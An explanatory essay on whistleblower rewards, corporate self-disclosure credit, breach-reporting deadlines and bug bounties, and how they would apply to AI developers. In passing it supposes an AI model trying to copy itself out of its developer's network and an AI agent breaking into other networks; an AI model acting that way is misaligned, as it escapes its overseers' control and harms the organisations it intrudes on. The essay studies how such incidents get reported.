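Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-center company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC, and the company fired him. In February 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, because its protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) explains that the ruling also struck down a 2011 SEC rule that had extended the protection to employees who complained only to their employer.

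The law firm Goodwin warned in *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) that employees might now skip internal reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect employees of public companies who report shareholder fraud internally, but they must first complain to the Department of Labor, usually within 180 days, and can recover only back pay. Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers go directly to court and claim double back pay.

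An employee with a good lawyer would probably report to the company and the SEC on the same day. The SEC report secures Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, and the SEC can still count the internal report in the employee's favor. The company can start fixing the problem immediately but has no head start in reporting it. An employee without a lawyer may tell only a manager, as Somers did, and find out afterwards that Dodd-Frank doesn't protect employees who report only internally.

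### What a company gets for reporting itself

The Department of Justice (DOJ) also gives companies credit for reporting their own misconduct outside antitrust. Until 2016 companies could only hope for leniency. That year DOJ began a pilot for foreign bribery cases, and it later extended the approach to other crimes. In May 2025 its Criminal Division committed not to prosecute companies that qualify, where previously it had offered only a presumption that it would not. The uniform policy of March 2026 applied similar terms across the rest of the department.

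To qualify under the 2025 text of DOJ's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, a company had to report misconduct that DOJ did not already know about, before exposure was imminent and reasonably promptly after learning of it. The company could not already have a duty to report the misconduct to DOJ. It also had to cooperate fully, fix the causes and have no serious aggravating circumstances, such as similar crimes in the previous five years. The 2026 policy keeps this basic structure but counts a wider range of earlier crimes as aggravating.

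A company that qualifies receives a declination, a formal decision not to prosecute. It must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims, and DOJ publishes the decision. A company that reports in good faith but misses one of the conditions for voluntary disclosure may get a non-prosecution agreement and 50% to 75% off the bottom of the fine range. DOJ calls this a "near miss", but the term has a different meaning in safety reporting.

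Suppose a company made $30 million from bribery and the bottom of its fine range is $100 million. With a declination, it would give up the $30 million. A late but good-faith report might cost it $55 million to $80 million in profits and fine combined. If it kept quiet until prosecutors found the bribes and then cooperated, it would pay at least $80 million, because the 2025 policy limited its discount to 50%. These figures exclude legal fees and compensation.

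Two companies involved in the same crime can both qualify for DOJ's voluntary disclosure credit, so neither has to report before the other. But a company can lose the credit if a journalist or an informant reveals the misconduct first. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of the aviation company AAR, which reported bribery before it knew that the government was aware. Foreign media had already covered irregularities, and another source had alerted DOJ. AAR lost the credit for voluntary disclosure but still received 45% off its penalty for its other efforts.

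The chemical company Albemarle also got 45% off, although it waited about nine months after finding evidence to report it. DOJ considered that too late. An official had said earlier in 2023 that most companies that reported within about six months had been on time. Both cases show how much a company can still save after losing first place or waiting too long. This weakens the reason to hurry, as the European Commission's discounts for later cartel members do.

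Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies on these decisions, list other reasons to stay silent. DOJ may never find out, the period for prosecution may expire, and a future administration may care less about that type of crime. Cooperation can mean years of legal bills, and publicity may lead to private lawsuits. In the waiting condition, these reasons correspond to a low h, a high g and a high R.

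### One complaint over 119 days

In August 2024 DOJ started a three-year pilot that pays whistleblowers in areas other programs do not cover. By October 2026 its subjects included corruption, fraud against the government, customs fraud and certain crimes at financial institutions (DOJ, *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*). Under the original rules, a whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million in net forfeited assets and up to 5% of the next $400 million (DOJ, *Department of Justice Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, 2024). The forfeiture must exceed $1 million, and the whistleblower must not be eligible for another federal program's award. Whistleblowers can't appeal if DOJ decides to pay nothing.

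The pilot also gives employees 120 days to repeat an internal complaint to DOJ. A separate exception introduced with it let a company keep its presumption of no prosecution if it reported within 120 days of the internal complaint, even if the employee reached DOJ first. Previously, once an employee had threatened to go to the government, the company's disclosure no longer counted as voluntary because exposure was already imminent.

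Consider a privately held engineering company whose sales staff have bribed a foreign official.

- On day 0, an engineer reports the bribe to the company's compliance office.
- On day 30, having heard nothing, the engineer reports it to DOJ.
- On day 119, the company reports it to DOJ.

The engineer keeps the day 0 date, so a colleague who went straight to DOJ on day 10 would not be ahead. If DOJ obtains a net forfeiture of $20 million, the engineer could receive up to 30%, or $6 million. The presumption in favor of the full 30% applies only to the first $10 million, and only if nothing counts against the engineer, so it covers $3 million of the possible $6 million.

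Under the 2025 policy, the company was also in time on day 119, and the engineer's earlier report did not matter. The 2026 policy is stricter. A company must now report "as soon as reasonably practicable but no later than 120 days" after the complaint, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. A company is expected to report even before it finishes its internal investigation, so if this one confirmed the bribe on day 40, it would have trouble justifying waiting until day 119.

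According to DOJ's current page on the pilot, the company must also report before DOJ contacts it. Prosecutors have had the engineer's report since day 30 and could contact the company at any time, so the company can't know how long it has.

| What happens | What the engineer keeps | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports on day 119 and could not reasonably have done so sooner | The day 0 date and a claim to an award | Its chance of a declination |
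| The company confirms the bribe on day 40 but reports on day 119 | The day 0 date and a claim to an award | Possibly a non-prosecution agreement and 50% to 75% off the fine |
| Prosecutors call the company on day 45, before it reports | A claim to an award | Mainly credit for cooperating |
| The engineer waits until day 130 to tell DOJ | A claim only for information that adds to the company's report | Its chance of a declination, if it could not have reported sooner |

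If the company wins leniency by reporting itself, the engineer's award may shrink. DOJ pays awards from forfeited assets, but a company that receives a declination may repay its profits in a form other than forfeiture. An SEC award may also shrink when the agency lowers a company's penalty because the company reported itself. SEC rules allow the agency to consider raising the whistleblower's percentage in such cases, but a higher percentage of a much smaller sum may still be less money.

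The exception for companies also changes the waiting condition. In the earlier example, where F is 100 and R is 40, the company reports immediately only if h exceeds about 2.3% a week. Under the exception, it loses its credit only if the employee reports and prosecutors then call before the company reports. If the chance of that call is one in four, the expected loss from coming second falls from 60 to 15 and the threshold rises to about 9.3%, so a company that would have reported on the first day may now prefer to wait.

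DOJ had a reason to accept the exception. Without it, a company that received an internal complaint might assume that the employee had already gone to the government. The company would then have little to gain by reporting, and less reason to run a good complaints system. Under the 2026 wording, the company still gets a second chance but must justify each week of delay.

It is too early to know how well the pilot works. In October 2026, more than two years after the launch, DOJ's page still listed the form for claiming an award as "available soon".

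### The False Claims Act: only the first suit proceeds

The False Claims Act, passed during the American Civil War, is stricter about coming first. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, such as a hospital billing for operations it never performed. If the government takes over the suit, the whistleblower generally gets 15% to 25% of the proceeds. A whistleblower who wins without the government's help gets 25% to 30%.

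Once someone has sued, nobody except the government can bring a related suit on the same underlying facts while the first is pending. The first suit stays secret for at least 60 days, and often much longer, so the government can investigate. A second employee may spend months preparing a case without knowing someone else has already filed it.

Suppose two nurses know about the same false bills, but one has a few suspicious records and the other has the complete billing file. Under the False Claims Act, if the nurse with the few records sues first and the government recovers $10 million, that nurse might receive $2 million and the other nothing. Under the SEC's approach, both could share an award, and the nurse with the complete file would probably receive more. The False Claims Act gives each nurse a stronger reason to hurry, but it gives the better-informed nurse much less reason to help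 if the other sues first.

A first-to-report rule could also encourage people to sue before they have enough evidence. Courts limit this by requiring detailed allegations of fraud, but they disagree about whether a complaint too vague to succeed can still block a more detailed one filed later.

The Act contains a first-to-report rule for companies too. A company normally owes three times the government's losses, plus penalties. A court can reduce the triple damages to as little as double if the company gives officials everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation and then cooperates fully. On losses of $10 million, this could save the company $10 million. But the company must report before anyone has started a case and before it knows of an investigation. An employee's secret suit can therefore end the company's chance of a reduction without the company knowing.

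DOJ's exception would give the engineering company up to 120 days to report, even if an employee reported first. The False Claims Act gives companies only 30 days and makes no exception when an employee reports first. This gives companies a much stronger reason to report quickly, but one that learns about the fraud late or needs two months to understand it may decide it has nothing left to gain by reporting.

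### Whether rewards bring reports in sooner

The evidence that rewards produce more reports is stronger than the evidence that they produce earlier ones. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares whistleblowing under stronger and weaker financial incentives in False Claims Act cases. Stronger incentives led to more suits. The government also investigated for longer, and it joined and settled larger shares of the suits. Both shares should have fallen if the money had mostly attracted weak claims.

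An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large suggests that money could substantially increase the part of h that comes from insiders.

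Neither result measures how many weeks earlier an employee came forward. To measure that, researchers would need to know when each employee first understood the fraud, including employees who never reported it. The first report should arrive sooner when more employees are willing to report. If one employee has a 2% chance of reporting in any given week, the average wait is 50 weeks. With three such employees acting independently, the average wait for the first report is about 17 weeks.

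Critics also worry that rewards weaken internal reporting, since an employee who hopes for millions might not bother with the company hotline. The SEC has said in past annual reports that more than three-quarters of the insiders who won awards first raised their concerns internally or knew that their managers were aware. This is weak evidence about employees in general, because it covers only winners and the SEC can pay people more for reporting internally. Still, most successful whistleblowers are unlikely to have bypassed the company.

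Awards have meanwhile shrunk sharply. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the following totals for the SEC's fiscal years, which end in September.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People receiving awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026, to early August | $88 million | 27 |

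A few very large awards dominate the totals. One person received about $279 million in 2023. In 2026, three people shared nearly 90% of the money, and 14 received less than $500,000 each. The number of recipients hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the drop to $60 million came from smaller awards. The SEC had about $319 million available in its whistleblower fund at the end of that year.

The agency also brought only 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen. The low number of actions probably explains little of that year's fall in awards, because the SEC pays awards after it has won a case and collected the money. It's more likely to reduce awards over the next few years. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower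 Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

Employees have not yet stopped reporting. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, including about 12,000 from two people. The year before, the same two sent more than 14,000 out of about 25,000. Tips from everyone else therefore rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. But many of those people may have been thinking of the 2023 awards, and some tips concern frauds by strangers rather than employers. If potential whistleblowers come to expect $300,000 instead of $5 million, senior employees with well-paid careers to lose will probably be the first to keep quiet. They are also the most likely to know about a serious problem early.

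### Dangers that break no law

All of these rewards depend on a violation of existing law. The SEC requires a securities violation and more than $1 million in sanctions, DOJ's pilot requires a crime that leads to forfeiture, and the False Claims Act requires fraud against the government. An AI developer can create a serious danger without committing any of these violations.

Suppose an engineer discovers that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of water utilities. The developer has not used the model for this or misled anyone about it, but has decided to continue with the release. The engineer would earn nothing by reporting this to the SEC, because there is no securities violation and so no sanction to share.

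If the developer had told investors that its tests found no such ability, the engineer might have a valuable report, but only because that statement was false. If a developer said nothing to investors about a much more dangerous model, its employees could have no claim. Several proposed AI whistleblower laws would protect reports about the danger itself.

Near misses fit these programs even less well. If a model tries to copy itself out of a company's network and a routine filter happens to stop it, there may be no victim, no profit to forfeit and no fine, but safety investigators would still want to know quickly. The programs also pay only after the authority has finished its case and collected the money, which can take years.

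When there is a violation, employees who test models for dangerous abilities might also face a waiting period. The SEC makes people whose main duties involve compliance or internal audit wait 120 days in most cases. An ordinary safety researcher probably isn't in that group, but this is less clear if the company also makes the researcher responsible for checking that it follows its own safety policy and the law. The exceptions to the wait cover financial harm to the company or investors, but not physical danger to the public. DOJ's pilot has exceptions for national security threats, violent crime and imminent physical harm, but only if they result from criminal conduct.

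DOJ's credit for self-reporting has the same gap for companies. US computer-crime law generally requires intent, so if an AI agent breaks into another company's network without anyone at the developer meaning it to, the developer may have committed no crime, and a promise not to prosecute would do little for it. If there might be a crime, a report sent only to a state agency or a federal regulator generally does not earn the credit, although prosecutors can make an exception for a good-faith report. A developer that reports an incident to a state AI regulator may therefore need to contact DOJ separately.

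### When an AI developer sells shares to the public

A company that wants to sell shares to the public first files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The statement describes the company's business, finances and main risks. For an AI developer, those risks can include its models' capabilities.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. In an amended S-1 filed on November 10, 2026, the company told potential investors that it had met this threshold. It based the judgment on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen its current models do.

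Private companies can also commit securities fraud by lying to their investors, so employees of an AI developer could earn SEC awards for reporting it before the company sold shares to the public. Liability is stricter for the registration statement for a public offering. If it contains an important false statement or leaves out an important fact that the company had to include, buyers of the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company that has kept an incident quiet therefore has to decide, before the registration takes effect, whether investors need to know about it.

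After the sale, the company must publish annual and quarterly reports and announce certain events within days, including serious cyber incidents, but it has no general duty to announce all important bad news immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

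In 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. It fixed the flaw without announcing it, and told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let much of the case go ahead, partly because a warning that something could happen may mislead investors when it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

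An AI developer could face a similar claim if it warned investors that its models might one day act outside its control while knowing that one already had. But the incident would have to be important to a reasonable investor, and a near miss that caused no losses might not be, even if safety researchers considered it alarming. Investors might even welcome evidence of a dangerous capability as a sign that the company is ahead. Rivals can also read the filing, so it carries the risk that Ding identified in public warnings.

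Going public therefore probably raises both the cost of being caught (F) and the cost of reporting (R). In the earlier waiting condition example, where F is 100 and R is 70, a company reports if h exceeds about 5.7% a week. If shareholder lawsuits raise F to 160, and the effect of disclosure on the share price raises R to 90, the threshold falls to about 2.7%. This depends on F rising by more than R, which might not happen for a small incident that few investors would sue over.

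Staff would also gain some protection once the SEC registration is in place, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would then generally cover those who complain internally about shareholder fraud. This would partly fill the gap that Digital Realty left. Employees would also have many more public statements to compare with what they see at work. An engineer who knows that a filing describes as hypothetical an incident that has already happened may have original information that the SEC would pay for.

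## Cybersecurity breaches: reporting by deadline

Laws on cybersecurity breaches mostly set a deadline for reporting and do not reward companies for reporting first. European data protection authorities, for example, may consider how they learned of a violation when they set a fine, but their joint guidelines treat a legally required breach notice as neutral, whether it arrived on the first day or the third.

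A deadline mainly affects companies that would have reported eventually anyway. With the earlier numbers (F at 100, h at 3% and g at 1%), a company whose cost of reporting is 40 waits at first, when another week of investigation is worth 2, because waiting a week gains it 2.4 and costs it 1.8. If the law adds a penalty of 5 for reporting after Friday, the expected cost of waiting past Friday rises by 4.8, and the company reports in time.

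A company whose cost of reporting is 70 may not plan to report, because with b at 1, silence has a net expected cost of only 50. The extra 5 it pays if someone else exposes it raises that expected cost only to about 54. The law would have to add about 27 to the cost of being caught before this company would report. A small penalty for lateness can make companies that already intend to report do so sooner, but only a large penalty for concealment will get the others to report.

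### Four deadlines and what starts them

Since December 2023, most companies listed in the United States have had to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They file the announcement under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the SEC's form for news that must be disclosed before the next regular report. The US Attorney General can postpone an announcement that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

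The rule is in force, but five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind it. They argued that public announcements conflict with confidential reports to other authorities, according to LexBlog. In April 2026, according to the law blog Free Writings, they asked the SEC again to rescind the rule, or else to make it much narrower and add a safe harbor for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity.

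The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to report a breach of personal data to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. The organization doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it can send the details in stages.

On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed to seek an extension to 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed on its own negotiating position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the deadline is still 72 hours.

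The EU's NIS2 directive covers the security of important services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing. After becoming aware of a significant incident, an organization must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of the fuller notice. The directive has been in force since 2023 but works through national laws. Member states had until October 2024 to pass them, and many were late.

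The early warning lowers b, as a marker would, but the organization gains no place in line because there isn't one.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting deadlines have not yet taken effect. Organizations in sectors such as power, water and health care will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

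CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, as Mascellino reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the final text was not public, so it's unclear how much CISA has changed its proposal.

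### One breach under all four rules

A hypothetical listed US company runs hospitals in Ohio and Germany. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 2, 2026, an engineer notices an odd login. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 4, the security team confirms that an intruder has copied patient records and disrupted operations in both countries. On Monday, March 16, the company's executives decide that the incident is material.

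| Rule | What starts the period here | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Judging the incident material, March 16 | Friday, March 20 | In force; banking groups want the SEC to rescind it |
| GDPR | Becoming aware of the breach, March 4 | 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 7 | In force; member states want 96 hours |
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident, March 4 | Early warning by 9 a.m. on March 5, fuller notice by 9 a.m. on March 7, final report by April 7 | In force through national laws |
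| CIRCIA | Reasonably believing that the incident has occurred, March 4 | 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 7 | Not yet in force; final rule under review |

If CIRCIA's deadlines were in force and the company paid a ransom at noon on March 10, it would also have to report the payment by noon on March 11.

These dates depend on when each period is judged to have started. If the German authority decided that the company became aware of the breach when it saw Monday's odd login, the GDPR deadline would have been Thursday, and a notice sent on Saturday morning would be two days late. If the executives had judged the incident material on March 4, the SEC filing would have been due on March 10 instead of March 20. Each further week of deliberation delays the SEC deadline by a week but doesn't change the others.

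### The reward for judging slowly

Suppose a fine for missing the SEC's deadline would raise F from 100 to 120. A company whose cost of reporting is 70 would then report if h exceeded 3.4% a week, compared with 5.7% without the fine. But the deadline doesn't start until the company has judged the incident. If the company puts that off, and the SEC has a one-in-four chance of proving that it stalled, the fine adds only 5 to F, and the threshold falls only to 4.9%.

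The SEC anticipated that companies might put off deciding whether an incident is material, so it requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. They can't wait until they know everything. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as a board committee postponing its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather its members, or a company loosening its internal deadlines for assessing incidents to justify a late filing.

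These examples involve fairly crude stalling. It would be much harder to show that a company had asked its lawyers unnecessary questions to delay reporting. Some uncertainty is also genuine. The executives in the hospital example might not know for days how many patients would leave or sue.

In May 2024 an SEC official suggested that companies could also use Item 8.01, a voluntary category on the same form, to disclose an incident they had not yet judged material. If they later judged it material, they would still have to file under Item 1.05 within four business days. This lets cautious companies disclose sooner but puts no pressure on others to do so.

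The other three rules give companies less discretion, because they depend on what a company knows about the breach rather than how important it thinks the breach is to investors. Under EU guidelines on the GDPR, a company is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and it may conduct a short investigation first. In its proposed CIRCIA rule, CISA expected companies to need hours, not days, to form a reasonable belief.

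A case against Twitter tested the European definition. In late December 2018, an outside researcher told the company about a flaw that had exposed some users' private tweets. By January 3, the US parent's lawyers had decided to treat it as an incident, but the Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data did not hear about it until January 7. The subsidiary notified the Irish regulator the next day and argued that it had met the deadline. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by January 3 at the latest, because a company can't extend its deadline through poor internal communication. The fine was €450,000, less than 0.02% of Twitter's annual revenue.

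### MeridianLink: when the attackers report first

In November 2023 a criminal group known as AlphV or BlackCat said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a California company that makes lending software for banks. When the company did not pay a ransom, the group filled in the SEC's online complaint form, accused MeridianLink of failing to disclose the breach within four days, and published screenshots of the complaint.

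The attackers had misread the rule. It did not take effect until the following month, and the four-day deadline would have run from when MeridianLink judged the incident material, not from when the group broke in. MeridianLink said it had found no evidence of access to its main customer systems and that the incident had barely interrupted its business, so there may have been nothing material to disclose.

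Still, the attackers always know about a breach, often before the company does, and a disclosure law gives them something to threaten the company with until it reports. If the threat raises h to 50% a week, the company in the earlier example should report at once, even if reporting costs 70.

The company could also pay the attackers to stay silent. Its net expected cost was 50 if it kept quiet under the original risk of exposure and 70 if it reported, so it would pay up to 20 for their silence if it trusted them. The banking associations' petition complained that criminals were using the SEC rule for this kind of extortion. CIRCIA's separate deadline for ransom payments would make such a deal less useful, because the company would have to tell CISA about the payment within a day.

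The attackers could not expect much from the SEC in return, because its whistleblower program does not treat information as original if a US court finds that the person obtained it by committing a crime.

### Safe harbors for reports and for good security

CIRCIA protects the information companies report. Federal, state and local authorities generally can't use information they obtained only from a company's report to punish that company. Nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit, and the public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request. But patients in the hospital example could still sue over the breach, using other evidence.

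A company can lose this protection if it withholds information for too long. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it first asks for the information, and an adequate answer gets the same protection as a report. If CISA has no adequate answer after 72 hours, it can subpoena the company and may pass what it obtains to prosecutors or regulators. The statute sets no fine for reporting late, so a company could wait until CISA asks and still keep its protection by answering, much as DOJ's exception gives a company a second chance after an employee has reported first.

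NIS2 has a much shorter provision, under which notifying does not in itself increase an organization's liability. It also invites voluntary reports of near misses, which must not create any extra obligations for the organization.

Until CIRCIA takes effect, most US companies that share information about attacks rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) explains that the act limits companies' liability for sharing technical signs of an attack (such as a hostile server's address) with the government or each other, and exempts what they share from public-records requests. The act doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over its own poor security.

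Congress has let this protection lapse twice, from September 30 to November 12, 2025, and for several days from January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A third short-term extension keeps the law in force until December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035. A longer renewal has stalled in the Senate, where committee chairman Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

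The first lapse seems to have done little immediate damage. Errol Weiss, the security chief of a threat-sharing group for health organizations, told Infosecurity Magazine that it had almost no effect on the rate of sharing (*CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*). That is one person's account of one industry over six weeks. Members of an established group who expected Congress to renew the law may have kept sharing out of habit, and a company deciding whether to join one might be more cautious.

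Some US states protect companies that had good security before a breach. Since 2018, Ohio has given a company a defense against certain lawsuits if its security program followed a recognized standard. Connecticut shields such companies from punitive damages. Neither protection depends on how soon the company reports.

This kind of safe harbor has only a small effect on timing. If it saves the company 20 in lawsuit costs whether or not it reports first, F falls from 100 to 80 and R from 70 to 50. The gap between them stays the same, and the threshold for reporting falls from 5.7% to 5.0%.

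Oklahoma's law, in force since January 2026, bases civil penalties on both security and reporting. A company that had reasonable safeguards and gives the required notice owes no penalty. One that gives notice but had poor safeguards faces a penalty of $75,000, and other violators can owe up to $150,000. These sums are small for a large company, but the law reduces the penalty for companies that report without reducing it for those caught failing to report.

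### How much companies hide, and whether the laws help

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that US companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was revealed, but by only 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed.

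The results suggest that companies withhold the more severe attacks, which would have cost them more anyway, so the difference is not all punishment for hiding. Amir, Levi and Livne estimate from the price reactions that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. This fits the earlier point that disclosure does less damage when outsiders already suspect the worst. Their data can't include attacks that nobody has revealed, and it predates the SEC's four-day rule.

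Every US state now requires companies to tell people about certain breaches of their personal data. The states passed these laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer complaints from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

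Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of individual provisions by comparing states that adopted each one with a weighted mix of states that had not. Requiring companies to notify only consumers had little effect. Requiring them to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 4%, perhaps because people who receive too many notices ignore the important ones.

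Critics of CIRCIA similarly told CISA that its proposed definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). An AI regulator that required reports of every odd model output would probably have the same problem.

Notification laws may also make some managers more secretive. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws*, found that companies became more prone to sudden share-price crashes after their states adopted such laws. They interpret this as a sign that managers were hoarding bad news. Crash risk is only an indirect measure of secrecy. Still, the result fits the waiting condition, since a law that makes admitting a breach more expensive raises R.

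There is less evidence on the deadlines themselves. The security company Redscan obtained records of 182 breach reports made to the UK's data protection regulator in the year before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Businesses took an average of three weeks to report a breach after discovering it, and fewer than a quarter reported within 72 hours, the GDPR's limit. In September 2018 the regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that about a third of the callers did not need to report. The GDPR had also made reporting compulsory for most UK organizations for the first time, so the calls can't all be attributed to the 72-hour limit.

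### An AI item for the SEC's rapid filing

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents, modeled on the cybersecurity item. A company would have to file when an AI failure or change meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

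They argue that the cybersecurity rule has made disclosure faster and more consistent, but give no figures for how much faster. Their evidence of a gap in AI disclosure is more detailed. They collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-Ks filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and used a language model to sort those with enough text by tone. Two-thirds were positive and about 18% were negative. Most concerned business deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. This shows that investors rarely learn about AI risks from Form 8-K, but it does not show how many serious incidents companies left out.

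An AI disclosure item modeled on Item 1.05 would keep its discovery trigger, so companies could again gain time by taking longer to judge whether an incident is material. It would also catch fewer incidents at the largest companies. A $20 million loss from a faulty model could be material to a small lender but not to Microsoft, even if the model harmed the same number of people in each case.

Strauss and colleagues deliberately base the trigger on business impact instead of what a model can do. This gives companies a familiar test but leaves out most near misses and dangerous capabilities. In the earlier water-utility example, the developer would have to file only if the discovery had a meaningful effect on its business, perhaps by forcing it to cancel a major product.

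The proposal would also not cover private companies, which in October 2025 included OpenAI and Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose reversing parts of a 2012 law that raised the threshold for public reporting from 500 shareholders of record to 2,000. Even without that change, Anthropic would come under the SEC's reporting rules if it completes its planned share sale.

Breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organization whose systems or data the intruder reached. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital may have to report under all four rules while the developer has to report under none. The proposed AI item could require the developer to report too, but only if the break-in mattered to the developer's own business. The AI incident laws in California and New York put the duty on the developer.

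## Security flaws found by outsiders: bug bounties and duplicate reports

To find security flaws before intruders do, many companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. Each company publishes which products are covered and how much it pays for each level of severity. The finder sends a description of the flaw with the steps needed to reproduce it, and the company's staff check the report, pay the finder and fix the flaw.

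Most bug bounty programs pay only the first person to report a flaw. The company needs to learn about it only once, and if it paid everyone, a finder could share the details with friends and collect several times. A flaw that the company's own staff have already found usually earns nothing either. Finders can't see the company's records, so they have to trust it when it says it already knew.

### Speed against analysis

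Suppose a finder can report a flaw today for $5,000. Spending a week showing how much damage it could do would raise the payment to $6,000, but someone else might report it first. Even ignoring the value of the finder's time, waiting pays more on average only if the chance of that is below about 17%.

For years that chance was small. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year, which is at most about 0.4% a week. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites an earlier estimate of 4.6% for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome, and a similar rate for Firefox. The paper also found that some types of flaw are much more likely than others to be found more than once. All these rates may be too low, because someone who finds a flaw after the fix is out has no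 reason to report it. But even if the true rate were three times as high, waiting the extra week would have carried little risk.

AI tools have changed this, because many people now run similar tools on the same code. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), as saying that duplicates had never happened before but were now arriving daily. In May 2026 the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. If the chance that someone else will report the flaw first within a week rises to 50%, waiting is worth only $3,000, and the finder should send a thin report today.

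The rule also gives later finders no reason to help after their first report. The company still receives that report, because they often learn they were late only after submitting it. But a second finder who knows that the flaw also affects an older version, or that the proposed fix doesn't work, earns nothing by explaining. The SEC's approach of sharing an award among people who add something new would help. Duplicates also help the company judge how urgent a fix is, because if two strangers found the same flaw in one week, an attacker could probably find it too.

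### When finding is cheaper than checking

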